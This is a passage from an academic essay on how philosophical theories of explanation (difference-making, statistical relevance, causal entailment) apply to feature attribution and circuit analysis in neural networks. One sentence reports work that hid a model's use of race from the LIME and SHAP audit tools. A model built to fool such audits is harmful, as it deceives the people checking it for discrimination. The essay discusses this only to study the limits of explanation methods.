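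This is a strong argument that necessity is not enough, but I don't think it shows that necessity adds nothing. A team that has spent a year trying to satisfy all three conditions wants to know whether another year would help. They might have learned from many tests that the conflict appears when the shares differ, but only the theorem shows that no amount of work will remove it. Elimination identifies what the conflict depends on, but not how strict the dependence is.

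### Strevens on the bridges of Königsberg

Strevens does not accept that such explanations are non-causal. He sets out his view in *The Mathematical Route to Causal Understanding* (2018), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it using the bridges of Königsberg. The city had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. On such a walk, a walker uses two bridges each time she passes through an area, one to arrive and one to leave. Only the areas where she starts and finishes can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but all four areas in Königsberg did.

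Elimination handles this easily, because her failure still follows when we delete the width of the bridges, the walker's speed and the route she tried, and loosen the layout to "more than two areas have an odd number of bridges". According to Strevens, that fact about the layout is the difference-maker, and it is causal because the bridges limit where a walker can go. The mathematics represents this limit and helps us grasp it, but it isn't a further factor. Strevens calls explanations like this "non-tracking", because they show how limits on a process fix its outcome but don't trace the path the process actually took.

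Woodward distinguishes causal from non-causal explanations differently. As the encyclopedia describes his account, an explanation is non-causal if nobody could intervene on the factor that explains the outcome, or if people can change that factor but its connection with the outcome is mathematical. Physicists give the first kind of explanation when they say that stable planetary orbits are possible because space has three dimensions. The bridges are an example of the second kind, because the city could build or demolish a bridge but couldn't change what follows from a given layout. The fairness example is also of the second kind, because a vaccine could change the share of carriers. So is the explanation of an output of $f$, as long as we hold fixed that the installed model computes $f$.

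Elimination keeps the layout and deletes the theorem, but this result is not evidence for Strevens's view over Lange's. Necessary premises are always redundant, so elimination would delete the theorem even if Lange were right.

The strawberries are a harder case for Strevens. The encyclopedia notes that the impossibility of dividing 23 evenly by 3 does not seem to come from a structure that influences a causal process. He could reply that the number of strawberries is a physical fact about the pile, and that it limits every way of handing them out, as the layout limits every walk. That would make the premises causal, but causal entailment also requires each step to match a causal link. The step from "23 is not a multiple of three" to "no equal division exists" does not match any causal link in what the mother did. Euler's step from odd numbers of bridges to the impossibility of the walk has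 the same problem. Strevens therefore has to either relax the requirement on steps for explanations of impossibility or say that the mathematics only helps us see that the causal facts rule out the outcome.

### Minimalist idealization without causes

If difference-makers can be mathematical, we need to know whether the minimalist defence of idealization still works. That defence holds that a distortion is harmless if it affects only what makes no difference. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that some highly simplified models explain in another way. A minimal model leaves out some or even all of the causal detail of the systems it applies to, but still behaves as they do. Jansson and Saatsi attribute to Batterman and Rice, among others, the view that such a model can explain by showing that the behaviour does not depend on the missing details. Lange replied to Batterman and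 Rice in 2015, disputing both their account and their case against the rival view that a model explains by sharing the relevant features of its targets.

Jansson and Saatsi attribute explanatory power to dependence in this case too. They distinguish three ways an explanation can be abstract. It can ignore what things are made of, ignore which physical laws govern them, or cover many values of the explanatory factor. The strawberry explanation does all three, since it would also work for marbles, under other laws of physics, and for 22 or 25 items. They argue that only the third kind of abstraction contributes to explanatory power, because only it shows what the outcome depends on.

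Suppose two neural networks both compute $f$ but have quite different weights because their training began from different random numbers. To explain why both approve the same applicant, someone might show that the particular weights don't matter. Showing that details are irrelevant justifies leaving them out of an explanation, but it doesn't show what does matter. We also have to identify the relevant feature the networks share, namely that both approve everyone with adequate income and low debt.

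So the minimalist defence doesn't need causes. An explanation model $e$ may misdescribe anything about $b$ that elimination would delete or loosen, as long as the output still follows from what $e$ gets right. For example, $e$ might give income a weight of 0.6 and low debt and guarantor 0.2 each, and approve applicants who score at least 0.7. Income with at least one of the others scores 0.8 or more, income alone scores 0.6, and the other two together score 0.4. This $e$ agrees with $f$ on every input, although the lender's program may contain no such weights.

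The exact weights are a harmless idealization, like the 5 kg cannonball. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 with the same threshold also reproduce $f$ exactly, so we can't conclude from the first set that income counts three times as much as debt in the model.

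## Difference-making when the dependence is statistical

Under ELIMINATION, a set of features either guarantees the approval or it doesn't. People who ask why a loan went through may accept a weaker explanation, such as that low debt made the approval more likely. Wesley Salmon developed a theory of this kind of explanation before he turned to causal processes. The philosopher Carl Hempel had held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was highly probable. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) required only that the factors cited be statistically relevant, meaning that they change the event's probability.

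### Relevance, probability-raising and causes

Within a class $A$, such as the lender's applicants, $C$ is statistically relevant to $B$ if

$$P(B\mid A\wedge C)\neq P(B\mid A).$$

One of Salmon's examples is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Men who take these pills never become pregnant, and this generalization, together with the fact that he takes them, entails the outcome. But a man's chance of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so they are statistically irrelevant and don't explain why he didn't become pregnant.

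To explain why one member of a class has $B$, Salmon divides the class into cells in which $B$ has different probabilities, until he has a homogeneous partition, in which no further attribute would change the probability of $B$ within any cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the explanation consists of the overall probability of $B$, its probability in each cell, and the cell the individual belongs to.

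In the loan example, 37.5% of applicants get a loan, and the partition has two cells. Applicants with adequate income and either low debt or a guarantor get a loan with probability 1, and everyone else with probability 0. Postcode is excluded because it doesn't change the probability within either cell. The partition recovers the lender's rule, but it doesn't show whether our applicant's low debt or her guarantor mattered, because having either or both would put her in the same cell.

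It also recovers the rule only if the records include income. Without income, the best partition has three cells. Applicants with low debt or a guarantor have a 90% chance of approval at a listed postcode and a 10% chance at an unlisted one, and the rest have no chance, so postcode now looks explanatory. Salmon could reply that this partition is not really homogeneous, since income would divide it further, but an analyst can't check for unrecorded features.

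Salmon's theory also allows the same facts to explain opposite outcomes. Suppose penicillin raises a patient's chance of quick recovery from a treatable infection to 20%. The treatment then helps to explain a quick recovery if one happens, and it would have explained a slow one equally well. Salmon accepted this consequence. Causal entailment rules it out, because premises that guarantee an event can't also explain why it didn't happen.

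A related idea is that a cause raises the probability of its effect, so that $P(E\mid C)>P(E\mid\neg C)$. This condition is symmetric. Adequate income raises the probability of approval, but approval also raises the probability of adequate income, which is 100% among approved applicants and 20% among refused ones. The condition can also hold when $C$ does not cause $E$. When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm often follows, so the falling mercury raises the probability of a storm without causing it.

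The philosopher Hans Reichenbach dealt with the barometer by looking for an earlier factor that makes the correlation disappear. Once we know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict the storm any better. Reichenbach said that the pressure "screens off" the barometer. Income screens off postcode in the same way, since 75% of applicants with adequate income get a loan whichever kind of area they live in.

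Screening off still doesn't show what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) points out that screening off also happens when one factor affects an outcome through another. People with good incomes might move to listed areas, or listed areas might have better jobs that raise people's incomes. Income screens off postcode from approval in both cases, and the lender's records would look the same. In the second case, moving to a listed area could help someone get a loan even though $b$ ignores postcodes.

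A cause can also leave the probability of its effect unchanged. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give the example $Y=W_1W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Changing $W_1$ always reverses the sign of $Y$, yet $Y$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever $W_1$ is. Similarly, for the lender who approves applicants with an even number of "yes" answers, no single answer is statistically relevant to the decision if all combinations of answers are equally common, although changing any one answer would reverse the decision.

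### Low debt at 0.7 and at 0.8

PROB asks an entailment rule to hold only with a probability above some threshold. If we apply it to ELIMINATION, a set $S$ of features is good enough when

$$P\bigl(b(x')=b(x)\mid x'_S=x_S\bigr)>t.$$

We fix the features in $S$ at the applicant's values, let the others vary, and measure how often the decision stays the same. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) defines this probability by counting, so every combination of values for the other features has equal weight.

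With only income fixed, three of the four combinations of debt and guarantor lead to approval, which gives a probability of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.7, income alone explains the approval and low debt is unnecessary. At 0.8, income alone is not enough, so the explanation must also include low debt or the guarantor. Low debt is therefore a difference-maker at 0.8 but not at 0.7, and nothing about $b$ or the applicant determines which threshold to use.

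The main argument for accepting this is that strict explanations can be too long to read. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* appeals to the limits of human cognition, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) suggests, citing the psychologist George Miller, that more than nine features are probably too many. Suppose a lender also runs 30 independent fraud checks and refuses anyone who fails any of them. A strict explanation of an approval has to list all 30. But if each check fails one applicant in a thousand, about 97% of applicants who meet the other requirements pass them all, so at a threshold of 0.95 the explanation can leave the checks out, and most people would prefer the shorter version.

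The drawback is that adding a true fact can weaken an explanation. Another applicant has adequate income, high debt and a guarantor. Fixing her income gives a 0.75 probability of approval. If we also fix her high debt, the probability falls to 0.5, because approval now depends entirely on whether she has a guarantor. Adding the guarantor raises it to 1. At a threshold of 0.7, {income} passes, {income, high debt} fails, and all three together pass. This never happens under the strict rule, because values that guarantee an outcome still guarantee it when we fix more.

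The deletion algorithm relied on that property and can fail without it. Suppose a shop's software blocks an order if exactly one of the billing and delivery addresses is abroad. Each address is abroad 10% of the time, independently of the other. We want to explain why the software accepted an order with both addresses abroad, and we set the threshold at 80%. With both addresses fixed, acceptance is certain. If we let either one vary, the probability of acceptance drops to 10%, so the algorithm keeps both and stops. But with neither fixed, the software accepts 82% of orders, so the empty set also passes.

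*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* points out that even when removing any single feature from a set makes it fail, a smaller subset may still pass. Here, though, the algorithm's answer is better than the empty set. From the empty set we learn only that the shop accepts most orders, which doesn't explain why it accepted this unusual one. As Salmon argued against Hempel, high probability can't substitute for relevance.

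Starting from the empty set and adding one feature at a time has problems too. At a threshold of 0.9, adding either address would make things much worse, so the search might add irrelevant features instead. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that Anchors, a method that looks for short sets of features with a high probability of preserving the prediction, uses a greedy search of this general kind and has no guarantee of coming close to the best answer.

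So far we have given all combinations equal weight. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) instead uses the distribution of the features, so that the probabilities describe realistic inputs. In the loan data, nine in ten applicants from listed areas have adequate incomes, so fixing a listed postcode and low debt gives a 90% chance of approval, compared with 50% under equal weights. Neither fact alone would reach a threshold of 0.8, so {postcode, low debt} is a minimal explanation at that threshold, alongside {income, low debt}.

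Raising the threshold to 0.9 excludes the postcode explanation here, but would not if postcode and income agreed more often. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* avoids a fixed threshold by choosing, from the sets of features that are simple enough, the one that best secures the output. Suppose we measure this by the probability of approval. If we allow two features, income with low debt gives 100%, compared with 90% for postcode with low debt. If we allow only one, income gives 75% and postcode 67.5%. This improves on a fixed threshold, but income and postcode would still tie if they were perfectly correlated.

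### Filling in a missing feature

SHAP requires the same choice of distribution. To calculate $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known, we have to decide how to fill in the other features on the application.

The simplest answer is a fixed baseline. If we fill every empty box with "no", the output is 1 for any set that contains income and at least one of debt and guarantor, and 0 for any other set. Income gets a credit of 2/3, debt and guarantor get 1/6 each, and postcode gets 0. But if the baseline is a refused applicant with adequate income, high debt and no guarantor, debt and guarantor get 1/2 each and income gets 0. Both results are correct, but each explains why our applicant did better than a different baseline applicant, so a user needs to know which baseline the method used.

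Averaging over many comparisons removes the dependence on any one of them. We can fill in each missing feature from the whole data set or only from applicants who match on the features we know. Either way, the average starts at the overall approval rate of 0.375 and ends at 1, so the credits total 0.625.

| Values filled in | Income | Low debt | Guarantor | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
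| "No" for every missing feature | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 1 |
| Average ignoring correlations | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Average given the known features | 0.267 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.175 | 0.625 |

The last row gives postcode almost twice as much credit as low debt, although $b$ never uses postcode. This credit is the average change in expected output when postcode becomes known, taken over all orders in which the four features can become known. In a quarter of the orders postcode comes first, and a listed postcode raises the expected output from 0.375 to 0.675, a gain of 0.3. In another quarter it comes before income but after debt or guarantor (or both), and raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. In the remaining half income is already known and postcode adds nothing. The average is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.175.

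Most of this is taken from income's share, because by the time we learn the income, we have often already inferred its probable value from the postcode. Debt and guarantor gain slightly, because they matter only for people with adequate incomes, and a listed postcode makes an adequate income more likely.

When we ignore correlations instead, a feature that $b$ never uses always gets zero, because learning its value can't change the average output, whatever else is known. But $b$ may still use a feature that gets zero, as in the example from Huang and Marques-Silva.

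A researcher can also remove a feature by deleting it from the training data and training a new model. Suppose the training data are the lender's past decisions, all of which followed the rule, and each new model predicts them as well as its remaining features allow:

- without postcode, it is still right every time;
- without income, it uses postcode instead and is right 92.5% of the time;
- without debt, it can't tell which applicants with adequate income and no guarantor got a loan, so it is right 87.5% of the time;
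- without both income and postcode, it is right 62.5% of the time.

By this measure debt matters more than income, even though inadequate income always leads to refusal and high debt often doesn't. This is because postcode contains most of the information the model would get from income, while no other feature can replace debt. Retraining therefore measures how much information a feature carries that the others lack. This helps someone decide which data to collect, but it describes new models rather than the model $b$ that made the decision.

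Particle physicists have used a related procedure to find out what a network learns. *Put it to the Test* reports that one team gave a network that separates signals from background additional quantities derived from physical laws, and its performance hardly improved. Another team used a statistical method it called "data planing" to remove such information from the data, and performance collapsed. These results suggest that the network was already extracting this information from the raw data, but they don't show how. *Put it to the Test* therefore counts data planing as explainable AI only in a broad sense that includes learning about the world through a model.

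### True to the model or to the data

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about which average SHAP should use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that averaging given the known features confuses association with causation, and recommend ignoring correlations in almost all cases. Postcode's 0.175 is a clear example of what they object to.

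Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. If we ignore correlations, we run the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as the teenage grandmothers mentioned in *Rational Shapley Values* (2021). Highly correlated features can also get implausibly large credits. Suppose a score adds ten times the income on an applicant's form and subtracts ten times the income on her tax record, and the two figures are nearly always the same. If she earns £20,000 more than average, ignoring correlations gives the form figure a credit of +200,000 and the tax figure −200,000, even though the extra income hardly changes her score.

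Those credits describe the model accurately, though they look absurd as a description of applicants. For example, a typing error of £1,000 on the form would move the score by 10,000. A stronger argument for Aas and colleagues' position is that a model may behave differently on unrealistic inputs. Slack and colleagues exploited this to hide a model's use of race from LIME and SHAP. Neither concern arises in the loan example, because every combination of features occurs in the data.

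*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that which average is right depends on the application. An analyst who wants to be true to the model should ignore correlations, and one who wants to be true to the data should take them into account. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) illustrates the case for the second option with gene expression in patients with a type of blood cancer, where the average that accounts for correlations identified more of the true underlying variables. The paper also proposes reporting both, by splitting a credit into a part from the model and a part from dependence among the features. All of postcode's 0.175 would belong to the second part.

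By 2026 there was still no single standard for handling correlations between features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, how to handle them is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. The paper recommends ignoring correlations for debugging and finding mechanisms, but conditioning on the known features for measuring predictive importance. It also describes a compromise that ignores correlations but fills in only combinations close to the real data.

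On the model-model question, though, Janzing and colleagues have the better case. An applicant who hears that her postcode contributed 0.175 will reasonably conclude that the lender used it. If the model ignores postcodes, the lender could prove her wrong by blanking out every postcode and showing that the model's outputs stay the same. An auditor who wants to know whether approval rates differ between areas is asking about the data, and for her the postcode does matter.

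This dispute is harder to follow because papers use "interventional" in different senses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses it for the average that ignores correlations, because that average amounts to overwriting entries on the form. *Rational Shapley Values* calls the same average "marginal" and reserves "interventional" for changing something in the world and letting its effects spread to other features. For example, moving an applicant to another area might change her income, but overwriting the postcode on her application would not.

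### What would happen to the applicant

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the second kind of intervention. To calculate $v(S)$, we set the features in $S$ from outside and let the others change according to the causal relations among the features. In the loan example, the result depends on why postcode and income are correlated, even when the model and the data are the same. If incomes determine where people live, or if something else determines both, setting the postcode doesn't change income, and postcode gets a credit of 0. If living in a listed area raises people's incomes, and this accounts for the whole correlation, postcode gets 0.175.

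Gao and Zhao use the example of a copied video to argue for taking such facts into account. If one of two identical videos is an unauthorized copy of the other, a method that uses only the correlation may split the credit for an outcome equally between them, but the original should get all of it. Their measure uses a diagram of the causal relations among the explanatory variables. They admit that data and a correct diagram generally only narrow down the measure's value. Calculating it exactly requires a further assumption about how the same individual would respond under different conditions.

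A feature can also matter to a model when it has no connection with the outcome in the world. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable if it improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose repayment depends on an applicant's salary, but the lender sees only the total her employer pays into her account, which includes refunds of travel expenses. The refunds have nothing to do with salary or repayment. If the form lists them separately, the lender's best score is

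$$b=\text{total payments}-\text{refunds}=\text{salary}.$$

An explanation that cites refunds is right about $b$, since adding £500 to that box alone lowers the score by 500. But it is wrong as a claim about the world, because people with high refunds repay as well as anyone else and the negative weight only corrects the total.

Being true to the data doesn't solve this problem. Take an applicant whose salary is average and whose refunds are £500 above average, and suppose that salaries and refunds are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If we ignore correlations when averaging over the unknown features, total payments get a credit of +500 and refunds get −500. If we condition on the known features instead, the credits shrink to +125 and −125. Refunds still get a negative credit, even though her refunds alone don't help predict her salary or whether she will repay.

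The gap between model and world matters in practice when a lender gives recourse, which is advice on how to reverse a decision. Sullivan argues that minimalist recourse requires a structural causal model of the features, even if idealized, because the advice has to identify what makes a difference in the applicant's life. She considers such models far from attainable. She also cites a survey in which Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues found that most work on recourse doesn't even aim for one, and she counts this as idealization failure.

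Suppose the lender refuses a self-employed courier with adequate income, high debt and no guarantor. Either low debt or a guarantor would reverse the decision, and both claims are correct as reports on $b$. But she can pay off the debt only by selling her van, and three in ten couriers who do so no longer have an adequate income afterwards. Selling the van therefore leads to approval with a probability of 0.7. If she has a relative willing to act as guarantor, asking him will almost certainly lead to approval.

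Sullivan suggests that PROB might be suitable here, with a causal model as its rule. She thinks another method by Karimi and colleagues could succeed, which uses probabilities because the causal relationships are known only imperfectly. With a threshold of 0.8, the lender would recommend the guarantor but not the sale. The threshold is less troubling here than in an explanation of a past decision, because advice concerns an uncertain future and the courier can decide for herself whether a 70% chance is worth selling the van.

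Sullivan's demand for a structural causal model is stronger than this example requires. The lender needs to know how selling a van affects the features that $b$ uses. It could learn this from an experiment, or by following couriers who sold their vans for comparable reasons, without equations for everything else. It still needs some causal knowledge, because it could not learn what selling the van does from records that only show low debt and adequate income occurring together.

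The same is true of advice to move house. Suppose we gave every applicant a listed address. If living in a listed area raises income, 67.5% would get loans. If it doesn't, the figure would stay at 37.5%. We can't distinguish these cases with any test on $b$ or from the lender's records.

Sullivan concludes that one explanation can both offer recourse and account for the decision only if it identifies the difference-makers in the world and in the model. She thinks this is unlikely when the main reason for a refusal is something the applicant can't change, such as age.

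### Statistical relevance as an explanation of deep learning

In *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, Räz (2022) uses Salmon's partitions to explain how neural networks learn, rather than why a network gave a particular output, and proves that the partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A statistic is a summary of some data $X$. It is sufficient for $Y$ if it keeps all the information $X$ contains about $Y$, and minimal if it also discards as much of the rest as possible.

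The minimal sufficient statistic for the lender's decisions is whether an applicant has adequate income and either low debt or a guarantor. The four answers on an application carry about 3.47 bits of information, allowing for the overlap between postcode and income. This statistic carries about 0.95 bits and still determines the decision.

Räz connects this to deep learning through the information bottleneck, a theory on which networks implicitly look for such summaries. In its usual form, the aim is to find a summary $T$ of the input that minimizes

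$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another and $\beta$ sets how much accuracy is worth relative to brevity. A layer of a network provides one such summary. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that training has two phases. Both quantities rise while the network fits its data, and then $I(X;T)$ falls as the network compresses its input. Compression was supposed to help explain why deep networks generalize, meaning that they do well on new cases.

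If that were right, networks would succeed by discarding what is statistically irrelevant, much as a minimalist explanation discards what makes no difference. Räz calls the resulting kind of explanation "general, mathematical, and subcausal".

The evidence for compression is mixed. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* reports that networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input, generalized well without a compression phase. It proposes a revised theory based on synergy, the extra predictive power that features have together, and finds compression in many settings where the original theory does not. But *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) compared compression at the end of training with accuracy on validation data, and found that more compression went with better accuracy in some experiments and worse accuracy in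 others. Both correlations were often strong. The effect seems to depend on the architecture and the dataset.

These results affect Räz's explanation of deep learning, but not his proof that the two mathematical notions are equivalent. If networks can perform well without compressing, the search for minimal summaries can't be the general reason they work.

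## Entailment tests on a network's internal parts

An explanation of an output can cite the parts of the network that produced it instead of the features of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations to recover the algorithms that trained networks use. A part may be a single neuron or, in a language model, an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. For each input, a part produces numbers, called its activity, that later parts use. The premises we remove then describe the activity of these parts instead of income or debt.

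### Switching parts off

Ablation replaces a part's activity with a value that does not depend on the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activity over other inputs, and resampling uses its activity on one other input. Activation patching also copies activity between inputs, but the experimenter chooses the second input to lack or supply a particular piece of information.

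Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two uses of patching. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". We can replace one part's activity in this run with its activity from a run on a sentence about other people. If the model no longer answers "Mary", the part was necessary. Or we can run the model on the other sentence and copy in the part's activity from the first run. If the model then answers "Mary", the part was sufficient, given the rest of that run. As with changes to inputs, these results are the same whether or not we call the interventions causal.

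Unlike ELIMINATION, these methods don't leave any value open. If they did, a part's activity could be almost any number, and a large enough value in almost any part would change the output, so no small set of parts could guarantee it. Researchers therefore have to choose a replacement value, and their choice can decide the result.

The measured effect of removing neurons can depend on what replaces their activity, as an experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal most hurt a small language model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting their activity to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activity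 was nearly the same whatever the country, so swapping it changed little, while zero was an abnormal value for them.

In Strevens's terms, we can loosen the premise about each neuron from its exact activity to "close to its usual value". Similarly, the lender's program that multiplied the postcode by zero needed a valid number in the postcode entry, but not any particular one. The 12 neurons help the model answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the country in question.

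### Three criteria for a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers claim is enough to produce some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit made up of 26 of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. This circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

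To measure performance, they took the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names and averaged it over many sentences. Call this average $F$. For the whole model $M$ it was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To run a circuit $C$ alone, they mean-ablated all the other heads. They then asked three things of it:

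- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every $K\subseteq C$, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in $C$ there is some $K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large, so every head matters once certain others are gone.

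Faithfulness and MAP both compare a simpler model with the original, but faithfulness is a much weaker test. MAP requires the same output for every input, while faithfulness compares only averages. A circuit that scored 8 on half the sentences and −0.88 on the rest would match the model's average of 3.56 exactly but give the wrong name half the time.

Faithfulness also resembles the first clause of ELIMINATION, because both remove whatever the explanation leaves out. But ELIMINATION requires the output to stay the same when any smaller set of the omitted features is removed, too. This extra requirement is redundant if removing features means leaving their values open, but not if it means replacing them with an average. For example, if one omitted head favours "Mary" and another opposes it equally strongly, removing either one alone changes the score, even though removing both does not.

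The second clause of ELIMINATION requires each cited feature to be needed while all the other cited features are in place, whereas minimality lets us remove some of the others first. We can see this difference in the loan example by treating each feature as a part and switching it off by setting it to "no".

| Parts cited for the approval | Faithful | Complete | Minimal | Both clauses of ELIMINATION |
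|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | yes | no | yes | pass |
| Income, guarantor | yes | no | yes | pass |
| Income, debt, guarantor | yes | yes | yes | fail |
| All four | yes | yes | no | fail |

Income and debt fail completeness because switching off debt leads to a refusal in the two-part circuit but not in the full model, where the guarantor still secures the loan. The only set that meets all three criteria is income, debt and guarantor, which is every feature that belongs to some minimal sufficient set. Wang and colleagues intended this result. In their example, a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins them with an OR, and they hold that an explanation should include both because the model uses both. ELIMINATION with its second clause would accept either circuit and reject the pair. The three criteria are therefore suited to finding everything the model can rely on,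 while ELIMINATION is suited to finding what was enough for the output.

The circuit of 26 heads did well on faithfulness, scoring 0.46 below the model, or 87% of its performance. On minimality, Wang and colleagues found that removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original, a low threshold, once they had removed a suitable set of other heads. Testing completeness fully would mean trying all $2^{26}$ subsets, more than 67 million. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no problem, but a search for bad cases found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's entire score. Wang and colleagues accept that their circuit fails the completeness test. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) suggests that the weaker requirements of sufficiency (the circuit produces the behaviour alone) and necessity (removing the circuit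 removes the behaviour) may be more useful in practice.

Even the 87% depends on how the experimenters removed the other heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeated the measurement and got substantially higher scores by ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads. Resampling activations gave lower scores than averaging them, and averaging over more sentences gave higher scores. Some methods gave circuits scores above 100% or below 0%. More recently, Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a selected part's outgoing connections, instead of only those the search selected, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

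A circuit that scores above 100% does not meet MAP's standard, because it outperforms the model rather than matching it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a circuit of 79 heads that kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. With another 110 heads, the circuit did better than the intact model. Some of the heads left out suppress the right answer. The paper also concedes that its account lacks the minimality of a sparse circuit.

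### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues added completeness to their criteria partly because they were surprised that switching off all the Name Mover Heads at once lowered performance by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name to the output. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the most direct influence Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off and so favors networks that can work without them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that backups also appear after the removal of just one Name Mover.

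On an ordinary run, the Name Movers supply "Mary", but the backups would have supplied it if the Name Movers hadn't. This is preemption, as with the prince and his grandmother, though this system wasn't designed to illustrate it.

When a test ablates one group of heads at a time and lets the rest of the network respond, ablating the Name Movers has little effect. Ablating the backups should also have little effect, since they do little of the copying on an ordinary run. The test therefore misses the heads that did the copying, just as the counterfactual test misses the prince's throw.

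Ablating both groups together can show that the behaviour depends on having at least one of them. But like the minimal change set {low debt, guarantor}, this joint test treats its two members alike, so it doesn't show which group produced the name on this occasion.

Causal entailment can separate the Name Mover heads from the backup heads. We presuppose the network's weights and that the computer works correctly, and start with one premise for each head's activity on this run. Then we loosen the premises as far as we can while "Mary" still follows. We still need the premise that the Name Movers together strongly favoured "Mary", but for the backups we need only the premise that they did not strongly oppose it. The first premise is like "someone threw the ball", and the second is like "nothing interfered with the ball's flight".

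Researchers already have a close experimental equivalent in path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced. The experimenter changes a head's activity only along its direct route to the output and holds the other heads at their original activity, so the backups cannot respond. Replacing any of three Name Movers in this way caused a large drop in performance. Halpern's 2015 definition of causation allows us to hold other variables at their actual values, so it should lead to the same conclusion.

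In the real network, however, four of the eight backups already behaved much like Name Movers before anyone switched anything off, so they probably contributed a little to the score. Whether they made a difference then depends on whether we want to explain the answer "Mary" or its exact probability. Hall had to stipulate that his backup neuron affected the target's colour, but a backup head can slightly affect the exact score on every run, which makes his objection harder to dismiss as contrived. The test separates the Name Movers from the backups because we restricted the premises to what each head actually did. If we also allowed premises about what the backups would do, we could derive "Mary" without mentioning the Name Movers' activity.

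### Many circuits for one behaviour

Backup heads are one reason several circuits can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is by training networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every input, and there were on average about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

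The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this is expected, because the tests asked only whether each circuit reproduced the output, and ELIMINATION without its second clause also accepts sets with unnecessary members. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits does not single out one explanation. Even the loan example has two minimal sufficient sets.

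Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 on the task with names. They penalized each new search for reusing connections from earlier results. Two of the circuits they found each scored 100% with every other connection set to zero, though the two shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of 20 searches, 11 appeared in all of them. They conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. If so, the case resembles the two guards with scimitars more than the prince and his grandmother.

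Their own results make me doubt part of this conclusion. When they intersected their circuits until only 11 connections were left, those connections still scored over 90%, so the overlap was a tiny share of all connections but was enough for most of the performance. Running a circuit with the rest of the network set to zero also shows what the circuit can do under extreme conditions, not what it does normally, so a backup circuit might pass the test.

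They narrowed the 11 connections down to three that score 86.7% by themselves. These form a path from the input through the first layer and head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a *Negative* Name Mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. A likely explanation is that, with its other inputs set to zero, the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers John's score more. That gives the right answer without the steps that Wang and colleagues found in the intact model.

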